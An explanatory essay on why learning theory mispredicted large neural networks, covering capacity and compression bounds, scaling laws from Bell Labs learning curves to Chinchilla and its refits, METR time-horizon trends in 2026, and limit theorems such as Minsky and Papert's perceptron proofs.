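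Peter Bartlett, who had proved the bound on weight size in the 1990s, worked out with three colleagues in 2020 when overfitting is benign in linear regression. This depends on how the inputs vary, so benign overfitting is not a general property of large models. In *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (2022), Lee and Cherkassky trained classifiers on handwritten digits with some wrong labels and found that the best small model beat the very large ones. They suspect that large models look good elsewhere because researchers usually test them on large, clean data sets.

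### Bounds based on compression

Neither implicit regularisation nor benign overfitting yields a guarantee for a particular trained network. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can, and Dziugaite and Roy used one in 2017. These bounds use a prior, which assigns a weight to every function the network might represent and is chosen before seeing the data. The bound on a trained network is tighter if the prior gave high weight to functions like the one the network learned.

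A closely related bound uses a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. If a trained network fits into K bits and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof starts with any one function fixed in advance. The probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The classical bound for N functions divides the permitted failure probability δ equally, so each function gets δ/N. This proof instead assigns δ/2^K to a function with a K-bit description. These shares add up to no more than δ if no description is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/2^K and solving for t gives the formula.

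Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had about 60 million weights and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs. At 32 bits per weight, a network of that size takes up 1.92 billion bits uncompressed. With δ at 5%, the added term is then 23.5, or 2,350%, so the bound is vacuous. If someone could compress the trained network to 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits, the added term would be 0.34. With a training error of 10%, the true error could then be at most 44%, which is informative when there are 1,000 classes and guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Lowering the added term to 0.10 would require a file of about 4 kilobytes.

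The number of weights does not appear in the formula. A huge network can have a good bound if it compresses well after training, which one can check by compressing it. The description scheme must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and the guarantee applies to the compressed network, which may perform slightly worse than the original.

This bound can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, which the VC dimension could not. Random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that has memorised them can almost never be compressed into fewer bits. The added term is then at least 107%, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be, because such a network gets 90% of new images wrong. With true labels, the trained network may be far more compressible. But the bound still holds for all functions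 at once, so it cannot help with the classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed, which stores noise in its weights, unless compression can remove that noise.

The best error bounds are no longer far from measured errors. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had a measured error of 11% to 14%.

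Language models pose two extra difficulties. Their error is usually measured by how low a probability the model assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), and this measure has no upper limit. The tokens in a text are also not independent of one another. Lotfi and colleagues in 2024 and Marc Finzi and colleagues in 2025 adapted the bounds to handle both problems, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. Some of these bounds tighten as models grow, because larger trained models can take up less space when compressed. But to count as non-vacuous, a bound only has to be lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all possible tokens, which is 15.6 bits per token when there are 50,000 of them.

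The bounds are much tighter when they cover only a small change to an existing model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted models that judge whether another model's output is safe. In one set-up, they described everything a judge with 8 billion parameters had learned from the new examples in 80 bits, compared with 576 bits for an earlier way of storing the same adaptation. With 10,000 labelled examples, the added term in the formula above would be 5.4 percentage points for 80 bits and 14.2 points for 576.

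These 80 bits do not include the original 8 billion parameters, because those were fixed before the new examples were used. The bound therefore certifies the adapted judge but does not explain how the original model came to generalise. A held-out test set of the same size would give a tighter guarantee. Lamb and colleagues prefer their method where labelled safety data are too scarce to set some aside. They also prefer it because a test score does not show which properties of a model help it to generalise.

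### Bad advice from true statements

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objects mainly to the advice that people drew from theory. Recht, who worked with Zhang on the random-label experiments, points out that the bias–variance formula is a decomposition, not a tradeoff. Mathematically, the variance doesn't have to grow when the bias shrinks, and both can be zero.

The large network in the earlier example had no bias and a variance of 16. Averaging 16 such networks with independent errors would reduce the variance to 1 and leave the bias at zero, although the combined model has 16 times as many weights. In practice the networks share some of their errors, so the variance falls less. In later measurements on overparameterised networks, the variance due to the choice of training sample stayed roughly constant as the networks grew wider or deeper, which also contradicts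 the extrapolation from Geman and colleagues' experiments.

Recht lists maxims from textbooks and from a first machine learning course twenty years earlier, including that a model which fits its training data perfectly will not generalise, that high-capacity models do not generalise, and that good test error requires regularisation. He calls them all terrible advice. They are false as universal rules, but regularisation raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network by 18 percentage points, so someone who followed the last maxim would have done well.

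In their place Recht recommends a procedure he dates to 1962: collect as much data as possible, hold some back, find many models that fit the rest perfectly, and keep the one that does best on the held-out part. He admits the third step still involves "a lot of magic". The procedure selects good models but doesn't explain why a model that fits its training data perfectly should ever predict new data well, and it works only for models that have already been trained.

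### Whether the old theory already covered large networks

Wilson defends much of the old theory. He says deep learning does not require the rethinking of generalisation that Zhang and colleagues had called for, "and it never did". He argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds describe the supposedly mysterious behaviour of large networks, and that much simpler models show the same behaviour.

One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of order 150, trained with a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term. If the penalty doubles with each order, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as heavily as an equal one on x. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is a straight line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The same polynomial can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson calls this preference for simple functions,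 in a model that can represent nearly anything, a soft inductive bias. In his tests on three curve-fitting problems, a polynomial of order 15 with this kind of penalty did at least as well as the alternatives at every sample size, including an ordinary polynomial of order 2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model equivalent to a network with infinitely many units, reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly random labels.

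The historical part of Wilson's case is strong. The reasoning behind the compression bound dates from 1984, and David McAllester published PAC-Bayes bounds in 1999. The statistician Radford Neal was studying infinitely wide networks by 1994. In 1995 David MacKay wrote that people who used Bayesian methods, which average over many settings of the weights, commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. But informative bounds for overparameterised networks trained on real data appeared only from 2017 on, after the networks had succeeded.

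The compression bound also doesn't explain why training leads to compressible networks, which is a large part of the problem. It shows only that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalise. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions take up a growing share of all possible weight settings as networks grow, but he says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compression. Simon and colleagues agree that deep networks probably favour simple functions, but note that theorists have described this bias precisely only in very specific settings. They do not know whether the right measure of simplicity is description length, the size of the weights or something else.

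Lee and Cherkassky go further than Wilson and defend the VC dimension itself. They argue that its critics wrongly tied it to the number of weights. For a linear classifier on N features, it is also limited by the size of the weights:

VC dimension ≤ min(sum of squared weights, N) + 1

The formula requires all training points to lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. The limit is set by the number of features in small models and by the sum of squared weights in large ones. The minimum-norm solution makes that sum smaller as features are added, so the VC dimension can fall as the model grows. Lee and Cherkassky put this value into a version of Vapnik's bound that is tighter when the training error is low. For classifiers trained on 800 digits to tell fives from eights, the calculated bound rose and fell roughly with the measured test error, including the second descent.

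The agreement depends on a choice that the theorem does not justify. Vapnik's proof uses worst-case constants of 4 and 2, and Lee and Cherkassky replace both with 1 because the proven values are too loose for real data. With a VC dimension of 40, 800 examples and no training errors, their constants give a bound of 20%, while the proven ones give about 94%. The smaller constants make the formula a model of the test error instead of a guarantee, so it should be judged by how well it predicts. The distance condition is also a problem. Lee and Cherkassky rescaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1, but a point with 1,000 such features can still be about 32 from the centre, which would multiply the limit from the weights by up to 1,000.

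Lee and Cherkassky acknowledge that applying the bound to deep networks in general is "difficult (or impossible?)", because nobody knows how to calculate the VC dimension that training effectively imposes. But they show that capacity control in Vapnik's sense is compatible with very large models, which was already true of support vector machines. Their defence is therefore stronger against the examples-per-weight rule than against Zhang and colleagues.

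LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong, took the opposite side in April 2026 in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* and its sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*. LawrenceC argues that the attempt to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds failed twice, first when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels and then when Nagarajan and Kolter published their results. LawrenceC thinks nobody has since produced a bound that explains why networks generalise.

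One step in the argument repeats the old mistake about upper bounds. LawrenceC writes that if the VC results for networks were about as tight as possible, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be useful on new data. That does not follow, because the bounds are tight only for the worst source of data.

LawrenceC and Wilson disagree more about what a theory should do than about the facts. Wilson wants a theorem that can distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised, and compression bounds provide it. LawrenceC wants to know which properties of the data and the training method make networks learn, and a bound calculated from the finished network cannot explain that. The results of Lotfi and Lamb favour Wilson on the narrower question of whether bounds remain useless for large networks.

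### Predicting the typical case

Simon and colleagues propose predicting what typically happens instead of proving worst-case guarantees. They call their programme "learning mechanics" and model it on physics, where physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Such predictions can be tested and found wrong, which makes them more useful to a forecaster than a loose guarantee.

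Their best practical example concerns hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the step size. In an ordinary network the best step size falls as the layers get wider, so every new size requires its own search, which is too expensive for the largest models. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and step sizes must change with width so that every layer keeps learning even in an infinitely wide network. When they trained transformers of different widths under these rules, the best step size stayed nearly constant. A designer can therefore tune a small network and use the same setting for a large one that nobody has trained yet. The theory strictly concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

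Average-case theories can also mislead. An earlier way of taking the infinite-width limit gives a network whose individual weights hardly move during training. Its behaviour reduces to a form of linear regression, and theorists can predict its test error accurately, but it never learns new features. Simon and colleagues note that the theory often overestimates how many examples real networks need. A forecaster who trusted it would have underestimated real networks for much the same reason as one who trusted the VC bound. In both cases, the mathematics described something other than the networks people were training.

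In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC objected that learning mechanics has mostly "retrodicted" known results, meaning that it derived them after experimenters had found them. LawrenceC made an exception for rules about hyperparameters, but added that one can also find those by experiment or from toy models. A few days later, LawrenceC partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, because Yang's method had turned out to belong to a line of research that had built up over years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. LawrenceC still considered the results of 2016 and 2019 "genuinely damning" for generalisation bounds.

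### Which accounts could have predicted success

A forecaster in 1995 who knew all of this mathematics would have seen from the compression bound that a network with more weights than examples need not overfit, so its size alone was no reason to expect it to fail. But applying the bound requires the compressed size of the trained network, which nobody could know for a network too large to train on any computer of the time. Bartlett's weight-size bound and Lee and Cherkassky's version of the VC bound have the same limitation. These results remove an objection to large networks without giving a reason to expect them to succeed.

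Researchers had conjectured implicit regularisation by 1998, but nobody could calculate how strong it would be in a larger network. The conditions for benign overfitting can be checked before training if the features are fixed, but a deep network learns the features that matter during training.

Neal and MacKay came closer to a forecast. They deliberately used models with very many parameters and expected no harm from them if the prior was sensible. They were right about overfitting. But a Gaussian process with a standard, fixed measure of similarity does not learn features, and learned features gave deep networks their large advantage on photographs. Bengio and LeCun's 2007 argument that vision would need many layers was a better guide to that part of the success. They supported it with measured error rates as well as theorems.

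Yang's rules predict in advance the best step size for a larger network, but not how well that network will perform. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably derive from a network's data and design how quickly its error will fall as it grows. Anyone who wants to know that rate has to measure it on smaller networks and extrapolate.

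## 1993 to 2026: forecasting from measured learning curves

Before they made their bets, Jackel and Vapnik helped write a paper on forecasting a network's performance from measurements. Training one network on a large database could take weeks, and their group at Bell Labs had far more candidate designs than it had time to train.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Curves* (1993) that training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best can select the wrong one, because some designs improve faster than others as data are added. They proposed measuring each candidate at several modest training-set sizes and extrapolating its learning curve to larger ones.

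### The Bell Labs method

Let l be the number of training examples. In the simpler version of their model, the two errors approach a common value a from opposite sides:

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

The constant b sets the size of the gap between the two errors, and the exponent α sets how quickly the gap closes. Adding the errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, so a few measurements are enough to find all three constants.

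Suppose a classifier has a test error of 8% and a training error of 4% after 1,000 examples, and 7% and 5% after 4,000. The two errors sum to 12% both times, so a is 6%. The difference between them halved when the data quadrupled, so α is 1/2. At 64,000 examples the difference should halve twice more, to 0.5%, so the forecast test error is 6.25%.

Cortes and colleagues first tried this on simple linear classifiers, where it worked very well. They then ran a harder test on a new version of LeNet, their digit-reading convolutional network, that had extra sets of pattern detectors. They trained it on up to 12,000 digits and fitted the curve to three measurements. They predicted from the curve that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000 digits. This forecast let them justify three weeks of training, and the measured error was close to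 what they had predicted.

So Vapnik had co-authored a successful forecast about an enlarged neural network two years before betting that nobody would be using big ones. The forecast needed no bound on capacity. The shape of the curve came from theory, since physicists had calculated, assuming a large number of weights, that errors in simple cases should follow power laws with α between 1/2 and 1. The group got the constants from measurements and also found that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory explained.

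### From learning curves to scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu fitted such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four, but the exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, below the range the physicists had calculated. Halving the reducible part of the error takes 4 times as much data if the exponent is 0.5, 7 times as much if it is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much if it is 0.07. Better model designs reduced the error for a given amount of data but did not seem to increase the exponent.

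Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, did the same for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%. They found that loss followed smooth power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the model's shape, such as the number of layers, mattered little.

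The measured curves also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

### The formula and its corrections

Two years after Kaplan's paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). One of their three methods was to fit the formula

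L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

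For Gopher, N^α is about 7,800, so the second term is 406.4/7,800 = 0.052. The third term is 410.7/1,635 = 0.251. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss therefore came from too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a network a quarter of the size can be trained on about four times as much text with the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues built such a network, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on a large set of exam questions.

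Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. By that measure, Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong by a wide margin. Hoffmann's team blamed the earlier study's schedule for reducing step sizes. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the discrepancy and found other causes. The earlier study had left out part of the compute, and its settings had made small models train badly, which made increasing model size look more valuable than it was. Kaplan's team had extrapolated faithfully from measurements that partly reflected how well each run was tuned.

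Hoffmann's formula needed correcting in its turn. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (2024) recovered the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also noted that the confidence intervals in the original paper were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The two sets of constants give:

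| Constants | Model | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Original | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refitted | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Refitted | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The original and refitted formulas make nearly the same predictions for networks of the sizes that people had trained, but they recommend different designs. For Gopher's compute, the original fit favoured about 40 billion parameters with 60 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit favours about 70 billion with 18, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods. The formulas also differ on where loss levels off as networks and datasets keep growing, with the original predicting 1.69 and the refit 1.82.

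### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb. It complicates the claim that large networks proved the theorists wrong. If each token counts as one training example, Chinchilla had far more examples than parameters, so it was not overparameterised in the 1990s sense. Baum and Haussler's figure of ten examples per weight would have allowed a network twice as big on the same text.

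The comparison is loose, because tokens are not independent examples and next-token prediction has no natural counterpart to a tolerated error rate of 10%. The classical bound would probably still be vacuous for Chinchilla, since the VC dimension of a network with many layers can be much larger than its number of parameters. But someone who believed the old rule of thumb in 1995 could have accepted Chinchilla without giving up the rule. Krizhevsky and colleagues' image network, with 46 parameters for each photograph, is much better evidence against it.

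Kaplan's advice would soon have led to overparameterised language models. Following it reduces the number of training tokens per parameter almost threefold with each tenfold increase in compute, and Gopher already had only 1.07 tokens per parameter.

Even so, Hoffmann's ratio does not vindicate the old rule, which was a precaution against overfitting. The ratio of 20 is the cheapest way to divide a fixed budget, and no term in the formula rises with N. With Chinchilla's text and ten times its parameters, or 2 tokens for each, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.93, which is better than 1.97. The extra parameters would help, but the same compute would help more if part of it went on text. (This holds for text that the model reads about once. A network that rereads a small collection many times can overfit.)

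Developers can also train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Small models take less compute to run, but Hoffmann's calculation counts only the compute used in training.

### What loss leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that trends in smaller models predicted some of GPT-4's results but not others. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. But on a task about judging bets by their odds rather than their outcomes, GPT-4 reversed a trend in which earlier models had done worse as they grew.

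Part of the difficulty comes from how people score abilities. If an answer is right only when ten tokens in a row are right, and the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of a right answer jumps from 11% to 60%. A smooth fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and predicting it requires knowing how many steps the task takes and how the errors combine. A well-known argument that transformers cannot reason at length relies on the same multiplication.

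A second difficulty has grown since. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and writing working code, among other things. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But this loss does not depend at all on the reinforcement learning that follows.

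The figures in Kaplan's article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises, show how much that omits:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI built all four. The first three had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the others but ranked third. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Forecasting the abilities of these models from their pretraining loss alone would have put them in the wrong order.

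### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the difficulty of tasks that models can complete by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

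*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

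In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best public model at the time had a horizon of roughly an hour. A forecaster who extended that trend from March 2025 would have expected a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026.

After only twenty months, the forecast from the seven-month doubling trend was too low by a factor of nearly four. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

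A forecaster who allowed for a change of pace did better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that recent progress had looked faster, so the forecast had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But November's 27 hours is close to the original median, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

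The individual estimates are imprecise. The March estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out of the trend. The analysis could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would create a bias that does not cancel.

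Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling between 2 and 30 minutes would partly reflect the choice of time as the scale.

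The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, whereas most work depends on context and on other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November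 tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The trend is therefore good evidence about checkable technical tasks, but using it to forecast the automation of whole jobs also requires an assumption about how far success on those tasks carries over to the jobs.

### When the method changes

A scaling law describes one family of designs trained in one way, but developers keep changing both the designs and the training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more out of the same computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. Kaplan still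 regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need compute.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, so 10^26 is about 170 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted formula predicts that this increase would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.88. Nobody could have predicted from those two numbers that models would go from answering exam questions to finishing software projects that take a skilled person more than a day. A forecaster who plotted ability against the public estimates of compute would also have had the wrong values for compute.

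Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private collection of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, a year's progress at the old rate takes about seven weeks. Thirteen points are few for estimating when the rate changed, and the second line is fitted to less than a year of data.

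An earlier change in the trend had a clearer cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The speed-up is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so supply the reward, and it may be smaller elsewhere. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the learning curve without changing its slope, but a forecaster can't count on the next change of method to leave the slope unchanged.

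### What would break the trends

A forecast from Hoffmann's formula assumes that the next model resembles the measured ones in design, data and tuning. The time-horizon trend connects models built in different ways, so it can continue only if developers keep finding improvements at a similar pace and keep paying for larger experiments. A fall in investment would slow the trend, and a shortage of fresh training text might too.

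The trend could also steepen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If that is right, the pace of progress now depends partly on how capable AI systems already are, which a straight line on METR's chart leaves out. Anthropic had much of the supporting evidence redacted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

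Theory is little help in choosing between these possibilities. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power laws, including the geometry of the data and how tasks divide into parts of different importance, but the exponents may also depend on the network's design and training method. Without an accepted explanation, nobody can calculate where a law should stop holding.

A slowdown would show up late in the measurements. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and because METR had seen no sign of the growth slowing. But a curve that will eventually level off also looks like an exponential at first. If horizons were following the usual S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the November figure, the slowdown would so far have lengthened the doubling time by only about 11%, hardly more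 than the differences ErnestScribbler got from changing the analysis. A forecaster could therefore extend the trend by a few months with some confidence, but would need a reason to believe that no such ceiling exists before extending it by five more doublings.

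## How a correct theorem leads to a wrong forecast, with cases from 1969 to 2020

A limit result is a theorem or formal argument that some class of system cannot do some task. Unlike a fitted trend, it seems to give a reason why progress should stop at a particular point. A forecaster can still draw a wrong conclusion from a true theorem, as people did from the capacity bounds. The mistake is usually in the step from the theorem to the forecast, and six questions help to find it.

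1. Is someone reading a bound as an estimate? People who worried about large networks took an upper limit on the error, often far above 100%, as a sign of how large the error would be.
2. Does the result cover every possible data set when only real ones matter? Baum and Haussler's lower bound holds only for some distributions, and handwritten digits turned out not to be among them.
3. Does the result count what the model could represent, or what training finds? The VC dimension counts everything a network could represent, including functions that training on real data hardly ever reaches.
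4. Does the result hold the architecture, training method, tools or compute fixed? The capacity bounds do well here because they cover any training method, although the rule of thumb limited network size only for people whose data sets did not grow.
5. Does the result rule out perfection when useful performance is at issue? Baum and Haussler proved only that a learner with too few examples has at least a 1% chance of missing the target error, so it might still succeed 99 times in 100.
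6. Does the forecast name an outcome and a date that can be scored? Hardly any forecast based on capacity did, apart from Vapnik's bet with Jackel.

A theorem that does badly on these questions may still be true and useful. They test only whether it supports a particular forecast.

### Perceptrons

In the 1960s many groups experimented with perceptrons, a simple type of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University had introduced. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out mathematically what these machines could recognise. As they defined it, a perceptron classifies a picture using detectors that each output 1 or 0 depending on part of the picture. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold, but not the detectors.

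Recognising figures without dents or holes is easier for a perceptron than it looks. A figure has a dent or a hole if some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it, so detectors that each check three points are enough. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece is much harder. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can do it if each detector covers only a region of limited diameter.

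The proof uses four pictures. The first has three parallel lines, much longer than the region any detector covers, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to the top one. The bottom line is loose, so the figure is in two pieces and the weighted sum must fall below the threshold, say by 1. If the left stroke moves down to join the middle line to the bottom one, the figure becomes one piece, so the detectors near the left end must add more than 1 to the sum, say 2. Moving only the right stroke also produces one piece, so the detectors near the right end must also add more than 1, say 2. If both strokes move, the sum rises by 4 and ends up 3 above the threshold. The perceptron then classifies the figure as one piece, although the top line is now loose.

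Letting detectors combine points from anywhere in the picture does not help much. On a 100-by-100 grid, a perceptron for this task still needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points.

These theorems apply to machines with one layer of trained weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" (quoted in Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). They called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They were also pessimistic about size, and wrote that larger systems and longer running times had not usually helped much when tasks got harder.

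Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) acknowledged that the book had demonstrated "something much less than this", and that it was misleading to suggest that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the approach. Researchers in the field had thought the same at the time. Widrow told Olazaran that the book defined a perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it couldn't do anything, while his own group was working with more complicated networks. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are also bad at judging whether a pattern is connected. One of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected and the other is not, but it is almost impossible to tell which by looking.

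The decline that followed had other causes besides the book. According to Olazaran, Widrow had already moved on to antennas and telephone systems, another leading group had given up when its funding ran out in 1966, and Rosenblatt could not get money for a large project.

The judgement about deeper networks was wrong. Minsky and Papert knew that a hidden layer could represent what a perceptron could not, but nobody had a good way to train one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained hidden layers with backpropagation. Their networks learned parity for strings of two to eight bits, another task that Minsky and Papert had proved impossible for perceptrons with limited detectors. The hidden units learned to count the bits. On the two-bit version, training got stuck only twice in hundreds of runs. Extra hidden units also sped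 up training, from about 245 presentations with two units to 120 with 32.

Papert was unconvinced. He pointed out that one network had needed 2,232 training steps, each on one of only four possible inputs, to learn the two-bit task. He also warned that networks "scale very badly", and that no theoretical analysis showed that results on toy problems would carry over to realistic sizes. He was right that the analysis was missing, but this was no evidence that large networks would fail, and they later did far better than small ones.

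### Training as an NP-complete problem

Even if a network can represent a good solution, finding the weights might take too long. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights classifies a given set of training examples correctly. A method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to solve a huge number of other problems quickly, including many with no known fast solution. Most experts expect that no such method exists.

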